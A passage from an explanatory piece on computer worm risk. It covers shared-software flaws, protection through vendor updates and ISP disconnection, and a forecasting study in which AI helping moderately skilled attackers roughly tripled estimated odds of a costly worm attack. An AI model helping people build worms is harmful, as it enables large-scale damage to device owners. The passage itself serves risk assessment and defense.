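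Shared software has a similar effect. If a million devices share a flaw, a worm that can exploit it can spread to any of them it can reach, whoever owns them. The device maker could be a hub for protection, because a single update could fix them all. This works only if the maker still issues updates and the devices install them, which is least likely for cheap, unbranded products. If updates aren't available or installed, internet providers could limit new connections or disconnect infected devices without having to find hubs.

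An AI system can also help people write a conventional worm, which would not have to carry a model. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked forecasters about a world in which AI allows many moderately skilled attackers to develop very advanced methods. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled, though the sample was small and the uncertainty high. A conventional worm could spread as fast as Slammer without using GPUs, so protecting the supply of computing power would not slow it.
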